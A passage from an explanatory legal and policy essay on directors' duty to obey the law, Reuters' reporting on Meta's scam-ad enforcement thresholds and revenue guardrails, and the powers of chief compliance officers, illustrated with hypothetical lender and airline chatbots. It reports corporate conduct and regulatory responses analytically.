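The proposed damages rule addresses a weakness in the present law, which may let directors avoid liability when a violation is profitable. Suppose a violation earns the company 400 and leads to a fine of 300. If a court subtracts the gain from the loss, the company has lost nothing and its directors owe nothing, even if the violation was deliberate. Under the proposal, the directors could owe the full 300. Lawyers disagree about whether the older decisions that subtract gains still hold.

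Two recent decisions support the claim that the present duty is unstable. In December 2025 Vice Chancellor Will dismissed a claim against a director whose sexual harassment of employees had cost his company about $1.6 million, because employment law already provided a remedy. Weeks later, in a case about sexual misconduct at the property broker eXp, Chancellor McCormick declined to follow her, reasoning that employees are company resources that a leader must not misuse. Bubb and Cohen argue that both judges were deciding, without saying so, whether company law should enforce duties owed to other people. Vice Chancellor Will's decision is on appeal.

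One problem with the proposal is that it relies on shareholders to enforce a duty that protects other people, although shareholders often gain from the violation. Elizabeth Pollman, another legal scholar, considers fiduciary duties "a poor fit" for restraining corporate disobedience. Bubb and Cohen reply that US law already pays private citizens to sue over fraud against the government, and that counting the whole fine as a loss would make shareholder suits worth bringing. Another problem is that their rule would leave shareholders as well off as if nobody had fined the company. In the example, the company would keep the 400 it earned illegally and recover the 300 fine from its directors or their insurer.

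Delaware's statute is also an obstacle, because it lets shareholders excuse directors from damages for gross negligence unless the breach is one of loyalty. Bubb and Cohen would classify obedience to the law as a form of loyalty. Otherwise, most companies could excuse their directors from damages for the grossly negligent monitoring that the new duty is meant to cover. Bubb and Cohen find support for this classification in earlier decisions but concede that this part of their case is harder.

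Companies could also leave Delaware. Texas allows them to bar such suits by anyone holding less than 3 percent of the shares, and eXp cited pending shareholder litigation as a factor when it considered moving there. Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company records in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) quotes Frank Favia, a lawyer who thinks even a shareholder-friendly ruling in the Blue Bell case could drive business away from Delaware. A stricter duty for every Delaware board would probably drive away more.

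A last objection is that directors who fear personal liability might spend too much of the company's money on compliance. Bubb and Cohen accept that their design can't entirely prevent this, though insurance and the high bar for proving gross negligence would limit it.

### A board that learns the violations pay

Suppose executives tell the board of an online lender that its chatbot misstates loan terms, in breach of a consumer law. The misstatements will earn the company 400 before anyone stops them, and the likely fine is 300. If the general counsel confirms that the conduct is illegal and the directors vote to continue because it pays, *Massey* clearly applies to them. It doesn't matter that the violation is profitable, or whether the law is central to the business.

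Few boards would record such a vote, so a court would have to infer the directors' reasons from their actions. In a 2012 case about the drug maker Allergan, Laster inferred conscious wrongdoing because the board had treated illegal marketing as "a source of legal risk to be managed". A higher court reversed his decision on other grounds. Bubb and Cohen imagine two boards that approve the same compliance budget. One stops there because more spending would prevent few violations, and the other because breaking the law is cheaper. Only the second acts in bad faith, but an outsider couldn't tell them apart unless a memo or a witness revealed the reason.

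The lender's directors would probably be safe if they ordered a real repair, even if it failed, given how Zurn treated the stamping reports. Leaving the chatbot running during the repair is riskier. The directors have a lawful reason to wait if switching it off would cut borrowers off from their accounts. But if the minutes record only lost revenue as the reason, the directors have knowingly continued a violation for profit, even if only for a few months. Bubb and Cohen know of no court decision that draws the line between a permissible choice about compliance resources and deliberately helping the company break the law.

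The outcome also depends on how clear the law is. Directors who honestly believe, on reasoned legal advice, that the chatbot's statements are lawful do not act in bad faith if a court later disagrees. If the chatbot breaks only the lender's own rules, the decision is an ordinary business judgment. The law is unsettled for many new kinds of model harm, and in those cases the general counsel's advice may affect the directors' liability more than the harm itself does.

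If the board never heard about the misstatements, the case depends on its reporting system. Honest dealing with borrowers is central to a lender's business, so a court could infer bad faith from a complete lack of reporting on it. A furniture maker with the same chatbot would face much less risk, because consumer credit law is peripheral to its business. Bubb and Cohen argue that a bank also acts in bad faith if it designs its money-laundering checks to miss transactions that customers have split up to stay under the reporting limit. By the same reasoning, the lender's directors could be liable if they approved a monitoring tool that they knew would skip the chatbot's most profitable false statements. If executives set up the tool that way and hid it from the board, the claim would be against the executives.

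## How thresholds and revenue limits worked in Meta's scam advertising

Reuters reviewed internal documents about scam advertising at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its articles, published in November and December 2025 and reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, give outsiders a rare but partial view of how a firm weighs penalties against revenue. Employees in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote the documents over about four years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". His objection is hard to judge because the articles quote only short passages from them.

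Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1 percent of its revenue for the year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one. Meta also said fraud brought in less than 10 percent of revenue, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. A narrower internal estimate covered only ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta showed users about 15 billion of those a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

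### Comparing the revenue with the fines

According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or a public figure. Staff judged that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. In another document, they expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

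Subtracting $1 billion from $7 billion a year doesn't give Meta's profit, because the $7 billion is revenue. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so when it removes one advertiser, another takes the slot. If a scammer pays $10 and the next bidder would pay $8, removing the scammer costs Meta only $2. Scams can also drive away users and honest advertisers, and fines are only part of the legal exposure. Meta staff calculated that possible rules in Europe and Britain making the company liable for users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Timing, however, favors keeping the ads, because the revenue arrives every year and a fine may come once, long afterward.

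Meta could block some scam ads without blocking all of them, so to decide on a safeguard, it needed to compare the revenue it would lose with the penalties and other costs it would avoid. A safeguard that loses $100 million in revenue and avoids $150 million in costs is worth adopting, even if the remaining scam ads still earn far more than any likely fine.

In the same November document, staff recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, instead of voluntarily doing more to vet advertisers. Stone said this was not company policy. A month earlier, executives had shown Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. They then decided to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent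 by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

Choosing countries this way protects Meta from penalties, but a victim in a country with a weak regulator loses just as much money. Delaware's *Massey* rule against knowingly profiting from illegality doesn't settle whether the plan was lawful, because whether Meta breaks the law by showing other people's scam ads is still disputed.

### The 95 percent threshold

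Before each auction, Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95 percent. This was its enforcement threshold, the score at which an automated system blocks an account, advertisement or output.

A firm that sets such a threshold can make two kinds of mistake. Let A be the cost of wrongly banning an honest advertiser, B the cost of wrongly keeping a fraudulent one, and p the probability that a particular advertiser is fraudulent. The expected cost of a ban is (1 − p)A, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pB. A ban is cheaper when:

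(1 − p)A < pB, or p > A/(A + B)

If A/(A + B) is 0.95, A is 19 times B, so a cost-minimizing firm would choose Meta's threshold only if banning one honest advertiser cost it as much as keeping 19 scammers. Suppose 100 advertisers each have a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would stop about 90 scammers and hurt about 10 honest businesses, but under Meta's threshold all 100 stay. Meta may never have used this formula, so the ratio describes the effect of its rule, not necessarily the company's reasoning.

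The threshold depends heavily on whose costs the firm counts. Suppose an honest advertiser and a scammer would each bring in 95 a month. Wrongly banning the honest one would cost the firm 95 (A). Keeping the scammer would earn the firm 95 but expose it to 100 in expected fines and lost users, for a net cost of 5 (B). The best threshold for the firm is then 95 percent. If the firm also counted 90 in losses to the scammer's victims, B would rise to 95 and the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

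The derivation assumes that the scores are accurate, meaning that 95 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95 percent are fraudulent. If the true number is 99, the implied ratio is 99 to 1, and if it is 80, the ratio is 4 to 1.

A model that enforces Meta's policies also can't catch scams that those policies don't cover. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23 percent broke its policies. The others, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation.

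In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. Those reports might have helped Meta catch some of what its automated systems missed. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent over 18 months. That may mean there were fewer scams, though people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do.

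### Higher prices for suspected scammers

In 2024 Meta began to charge suspected scammers more if their scores were too low for a ban. It called these surcharges "penalty bids". In an invented example, a suspected scammer would pay up to $10 for a slot and an honest advertiser up to $8. In a simple auction with no surcharge, the scammer wins by paying just over $8. With a 20 percent surcharge, the scammer still wins but pays about $9.60, and Meta earns $1.60 more. With a 50 percent surcharge, the price rises to $12, so the scammer drops out and the honest advertiser gets the slot.

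A small surcharge can therefore increase Meta's revenue from a scam, while a large one can stop the scam. Reuters reported that Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, which would offset part of the lost revenue. Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If those results are right, the surcharge didn't make Meta money overall.

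The surcharge is a partial defense of the 95 percent threshold. If it halves the harm that a scammer does, it also halves B, the loss from not banning the scammer. A firm that would otherwise ban at 90 percent could then justify waiting until about 95 percent. This calculation leaves out what the surcharge costs honest advertisers.

Charging suspected scammers more for ads does not stop those who can afford it, and they may be the ones who take the most from each victim. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more for ads instead of banning it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when.

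### Eight strikes or five hundred

Meta also tolerated repeated violations. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Other documents described "High Value Accounts" that could receive more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

Large accounts run more ads and so attract more mistaken flags, which is an innocent reason to give them a higher limit. Five hundred flags on a million ads might be a good record. But a firm could allow for this by measuring the share of an account's ads that broke the rules. Ignoring hundreds of strikes because an account spends heavily protects the firm's revenue even when most of the account's ads are fraudulent.

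The threshold formula doesn't justify special treatment for big spenders either. Losing a large honest advertiser costs Meta more, which raises A, but a large scammer reaches more victims, which raises B. If A and B grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same.

### The revenue guardrail

A revenue guardrail limits how much revenue a safety or enforcement team may cost the firm. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager overseeing the work wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

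If the revenue limit did constrain the team, it would have affected which accounts the team pursued as well as how many. In a hypothetical case, a team is allowed to cost its firm up to $10 million in revenue and has found four fraudulent accounts.

| Account | Revenue to the firm | Harm to users | Harm per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $12 million | $12 |
| B | $3 million | $24 million | $8 |
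| C | $5 million | $30 million | $6 |
| D | $40 million | $120 million | $3 |

The team prevents the most harm by banning A, B and C, which costs $9 million in revenue and prevents $66 million in harm. D stays, although it does more harm than the other three combined. Even if D did $1 billion in harm, the team couldn't ban it, because its revenue alone exceeds the limit.

The manager at Meta noted that the allowance covered "benign" ads blocked in error as well as scams, so mistakes leave less of it for banning scams. If mistaken bans cost the team in the example $2 million, it has $8 million left and can ban only B and C. The team therefore has a reason to avoid uncertain cases and favor a high threshold.

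Meta's $135 million guardrail was just under 4 percent of the $3.5 billion it earned in six months from scam ads with higher legal risk. But evidence suggests the guardrail was looser than it sounds. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from banned ads by 2.8 percentage points in 2025. That was more than eighteen times the guardrail, and would have been hard under a strict limit unless other ads replaced most of the revenue. In 2025 Meta also removed four fraudulent campaigns that had earned it $67 million a month. Losing two months of that revenue would have used up almost the entire guardrail, though it is unclear whether Meta counted the loss that way.

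### The China team

China bars its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. Those companies paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of its China revenue, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which let smaller agencies use their accounts. Meta gave these accounts special protection. When its automated systems flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. One of Meta's official partners, Yinolink, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension".

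To test the system, Horwitz used intermediaries to buy ads asking people if they wanted a 10 percent weekly return. More than 20,000 users saw them. Meta's AI advertising tool, Advantage+, suggested ten variants, including one that offered "a steady weekly income with our proven system". He declined to use them. After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted its public directory of partner agencies and said it was reviewing the program.

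In 2024 Meta created a team to deal with fraud from China. In the second half of that year, banned ads fell from 19 to 9 percent of China revenue. The team was then asked to pause its work, which a late 2024 document attributed to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests, and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. Half of the advertising from the newly verified agencies broke Meta's rules, and the company restored the freeze late in 2024.

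By mid-2025, banned ads were back up to about 16 percent of Meta's China revenue. At 2024 sales, the difference between 9 and 16 percent is about $1.3 billion a year.

Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order Meta to disband it. He said Zuckerberg told the teams working on scams "to redouble efforts to reduce them all across the globe, including in China". Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had asked for.

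The fall and the rebound suggest that Meta knew how to reduce the fraud, whatever its reason for stopping. In February 2025 managers gave up the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of other ads and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta did this to focus on the most serious harms to users worldwide.

In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than three-quarters of that spending came from accounts with partner protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

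The enforcement team proposed closing a small group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to confirm that colleagues in charge of advertising growth wouldn't object. The team may have had formal authority to close accounts, but in practice it shared that decision with people who gained from keeping them open. Stone said that the numbers in the document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

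### The playbook for regulators

Meta could also protect its revenue by persuading governments not to demand stricter checks. Regulators in several countries wanted it to verify every advertiser's identity. Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, describes how Meta responded.

Staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8 percent. That would be about $7.9 billion a year, based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks but chose to wait until a law required it. Policy staff planned to announce in the first half of 2025 that Meta would voluntarily verify all advertisers, but leaders postponed the announcement and then canceled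 it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that 70 percent of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

The documents refer to a "general global playbook" for delaying mandatory verification. Under this playbook, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme a year before a government was likely to act, and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, Meta would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification compulsory for everyone, Meta would ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

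Meta developed another tactic in Japan, where officials were searching its Ad Library, a public database of its ads, to see how well the company dealt with scams. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people used in those searches, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta feared, and the company adopted the tactic in other markets.

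Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Removing them was beneficial, but it still made the library a poor measure of fraud. If 50 of 1,000 scam ads contain the words that officials search for, deleting those 50 reduces the number of scam ads by 5 percent, but the officials' searches no longer find any.

Meta behaved differently when the penalties were high enough. Taiwan told Meta it would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, so it would be cheaper to leave the market. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers instead. Taiwan's digital ministry said that scam ads involving investments fell by 96 percent and those impersonating people by 94 percent, though the ministry had also introduced its own system for scanning ads. In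 Meta's tests in Taiwan and other places with such rules, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29 percent.

When Meta's system could no longer show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it showed them more often in the advertiser's other target countries. This moved part of the harm to those countries and recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff concluded that verification would only relocate scams unless Meta enforced it worldwide.

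### Lawsuits and investigations since the leak

After the first article, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued the company in December 2025, and its Department of Justice called the suit the first effort by an attorney general to address fraud on Meta's platforms (*V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*). The territory wants civil penalties, a court order and the surrender of profits (VI Consortium, 2026). Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations.

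Santa Clara County sued Meta in May 2026. The county alleges that Meta used guardrails to block anti-scam efforts that cost too much, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). It also claims that Meta can adjust the volume of scam ads to hit revenue targets, Quartz (2026) reported. The Reuters articles don't make that claim, and the county makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct knowledge. Meta replied that it aggressively fights scams because they are bad for the company and its users.

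On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam advertising. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the state is asking for a penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers and the surrender of Meta's gains. The state argues that Meta not only carried the ads but also helped advertisers design them and target likely victims (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded".

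In its defense, Meta said that over the past year it had removed more than 159 million scam ads, expanded advertiser verification and added warnings about suspicious friend requests. The removal count doesn't measure how many scams remain. Platformer pointed out that no platform publishes how common scams are, so outsiders can't easily compare Meta with its competitors.

Private plaintiffs have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over investment schemes that had cost people nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The judge dismissed them because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims, so the decision doesn't vindicate Meta's handling of the ads. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, is also suing. It disputes Meta's argument that Section 230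 shields the company from such claims, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). As of early December 2026, no US court is known to have held Meta liable for scam advertising.

Meta's internal estimate of up to $1 billion in penalties now looks low. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its platforms to addict children. Then, the day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about data privacy. Neither case concerned scams, but they changed what a firm in Meta's position should expect from a consumer-protection suit. *Rhode Island scam-ad suit adds to Meta's legal bill* (Owens, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring Meta's debt reached a record after the New Mexico order.

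On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The EU could fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025 (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026), so the fine could exceed $12 billion.

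Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. One remedy the Commission suggests is advertiser verification, which Meta had declined to adopt everywhere because of its cost.

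## What powers a chief compliance officer has

Chief compliance officers (CCOs) can differ widely in their influence over a model that makes money by misbehaving. Some may be able to stop its launch, while others can only comment on it. A CCO may have the right to see information, be consulted, delay or veto a decision, and reach the board without going through management, and may also be protected from dismissal.

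### One launch under six powers

Suppose an airline plans to launch a ticket-selling chatbot on June 1. In a trial, the chatbot raised revenue by $2 million a month, but in 3 percent of its chats it promised a refund on a nonrefundable ticket.

A CCO who relies on the sales team's summary may never hear about the false promises. If the team sends her 20 chats picked at random, there is a 54 percent chance that none contains a false promise. If she can open the logs herself and reads 200 random chats, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. Access to information doesn't stop any harm by itself, but she needs it to use her other powers well.

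If the airline has to consult its chief compliance officer, the head of sales must ask for her opinion before June 1, but he can ignore it. If she objects in writing, executives will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know, and proof that they knew can raise a fine.

If the chief compliance officer could hold the launch for 30 days, using that right would postpone about $2 million in revenue and give engineers time to repair the chatbot. But the head of sales could wait for the 30 days to pass. Delay is therefore most useful when the repair is quick or the launch date matters, as it would just before the summer season.

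A chief compliance officer with a veto can stop a launch without persuading anyone else. If the head of sales wants the launch to go ahead, he has to change her mind or ask the chief executive to overrule her, and the chief executive then becomes answerable for the decision. Firms can also give a veto to a committee, as some AI developers do.

A veto over launches may not cover changes made afterward. If the airline retrains the chatbot every week, the false promises could first appear in August, in a version that nobody submitted for approval. The CCO would then need the power to withdraw a running model, which is harder to use than a veto because the airline already relies on the extra $2 million a month.

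A chief compliance officer with access to the board can tell the directors about the 3 percent herself, instead of handing a report to a chief executive who decides what they see. Under Delaware's oversight duty, directors risk liability if they ignore a warning, so the chief executive may prefer to repair the chatbot before she speaks to them.

A chief compliance officer can use her other powers more freely if she is protected from dismissal. If the chief executive can fire her and appoint someone more agreeable, her veto lasts only until her replacement arrives. Even if nobody can fire her, she may lose her staff, budget or bonus.

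### What the Sentencing Guidelines reward

US criminal law gives firms a financial reason to grant some of these powers. When sentencing a company, a federal judge consults the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), and section 8B2.1 describes the kind of compliance program that can lower the fine. To qualify, the company must make a senior executive responsible for the program and assign specific people to run it day to day. Those people need "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the board or one of its committees.

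The program must also fit the business. In one of the Commission's examples, a company whose salespeople have some freedom in how they describe a product must have procedures to prevent and detect fraud. The airline's chatbot can also vary how it describes what the airline sells.

To set a fine, the judge starts with a base amount. This is normally the largest of three figures: a sum from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, and any loss that it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then multiplies the base by numbers that depend on a culpability score. The score starts at 5 points, and an effective compliance program takes off 3. Suppose that a company with 5,000 employees gained $10 million from a crime, and that this is its base fine:

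| Circumstances | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| No manager involved, no effective program | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| No manager involved, effective program | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Senior executive condoned the crime, no credit for the program | 10 | $20 million to $40 million |
| Senior executive condoned the crime, credit for the program | 7 | $14 million to $28 million |

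A company normally loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. It can keep the credit only if it meets four conditions. The people who run the program must have express authority to speak to the board personally, promptly about any possible crime and at least once a year about how the program is working. The program must have detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to. The company must have reported the crime promptly to the authorities. Nobody who runs the program can have been involved in the crime.

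In the example, meeting those conditions cuts the fine by $6 million to $12 million. A company that also reports the crime before any threat of exposure, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility can take another 5 points off its score, which would bring the fine down to between $4 million and $8 million.

The Guidelines leave most of the CCO's position up to the firm. They don't specify who should supervise her, and they don't require that she have a veto or protection from dismissal. A small company can use existing staff instead of a separate compliance department. The fine reduction applies only in criminal cases, and many of the lawsuits over models are civil.

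Few companies receive the fine reduction for having a compliance program. In fiscal 2025, judges applied the fine guideline to 36 organizations, and 35 of them had no compliance program, according to U.S. Sentencing Commission figures. Programs may still be useful, because companies with good ones may commit fewer crimes or may persuade prosecutors not to charge them.

### What prosecutors ask

Federal prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges, what penalty to seek and whether to require a monitor, an outside party who examines the company's conduct and reports on it. They take their questions about the program from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). In March 2026, the lawyers Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar still based their advice on this version in *AI and Corporate Compliance* (2026).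 Later that month, the department issued its first uniform policy on corporate crime for every division except antitrust, according to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

Many of the questions test whether a CCO's powers exist in practice. Prosecutors ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal, whether the company has refused requests for resources and why, and whether senior managers attend compliance staff's meetings with directors. They also ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need, and whether the company spends far more on technology to find business than to detect misconduct. An airline would have trouble with the last question if its sales team had a live dashboard while its CCO had to wait for a monthly spreadsheet.

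The 2024 revision added questions about AI. Prosecutors ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, how it limits unintended consequences and misuse by insiders, and whether its controls restrict a system to its intended purpose. They also ask what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess AI. The airline's chatbot, which promises false refunds in 3 percent of conversations, is worse than the human agents if they do so in 1 percent and better if they do so in 5 percent, although its false promises may still be illegal.

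Another question concerns the accuracy, precision and recall of the company's data analytics models. Suppose that 300 of the airline's 10,000 chats contain a false promise, and that a monitoring model flags 200 chats, 150 of them correctly. The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 75 percent, but its recall is only 50 percent because it misses half of the false promises. A CCO who sees only the precision figure could think the monitoring works well.

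The Justice Department calls its questions "neither a checklist nor a formula", and a company may choose any structure that it can justify. But it may not learn whether prosecutors accept the justification until they are already investigating. Some compliance staff worried that the questions made them responsible for the safe use of AI (Nicodemus, *Worries DOJ is dumping AI responsibilities on compliance departments in ECCP update*). The questions are addressed to the company, so it could give that job to someone else. If it gives the job to the chief compliance officer without the power to hold back a model, she can't carry it out.

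### Independence under the Digital Services Act

European law is more specific about very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*) requires these firms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks and violations. The firm can't remove the head without that body's prior approval, and it must give regulators the head's name and contact details. The EU's Digital Markets Act (text in Prighter's *Investigate, Enforcement and Monitoring powers*) requires a very similar compliance function at the firms it calls gatekeepers.

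Article 41 makes compliance officers responsible for more than they have the power to enforce. They must ensure that the firm identifies the systemic risks covered by the Act and takes reasonable, effective measures against them. But the head of compliance can only raise concerns and issue warnings, while the management body remains responsible for the decision. If that body decides to leave a profitable recommendation model unchanged, Article 41 gives the head of compliance no veto.

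Protection from dismissal also depends on who sits on the management body. Article 41 describes this body as having both supervisory and managerial functions, and does not bar executives from voting to dismiss a compliance officer who has criticized their product. An officer is safer if most members have no stake in that product.

Meta has the compliance function that Article 41 requires for Facebook and Instagram, but the European Commission still issued preliminary findings against the company over scam ads. Meta disputes those findings.

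### The structure that the FTC ordered at Facebook

In 2019 the FTC went further and redesigned part of the management of Facebook, now Meta. It had alleged that the company broke a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal data. It also alleged that Facebook enforced its privacy rules against app developers inconsistently, often based on whether it benefited financially from the developer.

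Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to follow a new order for 20 years. The order created a privacy committee of independent directors, who can be removed only by a supermajority of the board. The company also had to appoint compliance officers for its privacy program. The committee approves these officers and only the committee can remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg cannot fire an officer who objects to a product.

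Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is following the required privacy program, and every year that it is following the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certification risks civil and criminal penalties. That risk gives the chief executive a reason to ask the officers what they know, and gives them a reason not to sign just because he wants them to.

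Facebook must also review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before introducing it, and document its decisions. The officers report on these reviews every quarter to Zuckerberg and to an outside assessor. The assessor must gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on management's assurances, and reports to the privacy committee. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

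As the FTC describes it, the order requires the company to finish a review before a launch but does not let the compliance officers forbid the launch. The company still decides how much privacy risk is acceptable, within the law and the order's specific bans. Because the order deals with privacy, it did not give the same protection to the Meta staff who later tried to reduce scam advertising.

The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by 3 votes to 2, and its terms are still in dispute. The order took effect in 2020. In 2023 the FTC moved to reopen it, alleging that Meta had violated its terms, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. The agency wanted to ban Meta from profiting from minors' data and to tighten the limits on facial recognition, according to KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says*.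 Meta called the proposal a "political stunt" and said its investment in its privacy program since 2019 would reach $5 billion by the end of 2023, The Record reported.

Courts at first refused to halt the FTC's proceedings. In May 2025 an appeals court revived Meta's challenge because a provision of the order gave the lower court jurisdiction (MLex, *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived*, 2025). The government replied that Meta had settled under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, April 2026). Meta's lawyer has told the judge that the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). No ruling on Meta's renewed motion is known as of early December 2026.

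### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

Many chief compliance officers (CCOs) work under the general counsel, the firm's top lawyer. Nicodemus reported that in *Compliance Week*'s 2025 survey, CCOs were more likely to answer to the general counsel or legal department than to any other executive or governing body. In a 2024 survey by the recruiting firm BarkerGilmore, 53 percent of CCOs at public companies and 43 percent at private ones reported to the general counsel.

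The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (2026) found that 64 percent of 1,049 top lawyers oversaw compliance. This result is similar to the other figures but not directly comparable, because a lawyer can oversee compliance at a firm that has no separate CCO.

Joseph Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, argues for separating the jobs of chief compliance officer (CCO) and general counsel. In his example, a CCO wants to tell regulators about a possible violation, while the general counsel wants to keep quiet until the firm has more evidence or the matter has passed. If the CCO works for the general counsel, the chief executive may hear only the argument for keeping quiet. Burke thinks the chief executive should hear both arguments before deciding.

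Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued instead in 2010 that an experienced general counsel, trusted by the chief executive, should manage both legal and compliance as a kind of "lawyer-statesman". He saw compliance as mainly a matter of managing processes. Donna Boehme, a compliance consultant, replied that most compliance work has little to do with law, because it consists of building controls that involve every part of the business. Heineman later accepted that the CCO's job is a full-time one and softened his opposition to the role's independence, but kept his model.

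Burke objects that few general counsels have the standing Heineman had at General Electric. But many have good access to power. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's survey, 84 percent reported to the chief executive and 79 percent almost always attended board meetings. At the airline, a general counsel who supports the CCO could get the chatbot stopped faster than an independent CCO whom the chief executive ignores. The arrangement fails when the general counsel disagrees with the CCO, for instance because he thinks the airline would win any lawsuit over the refunds.

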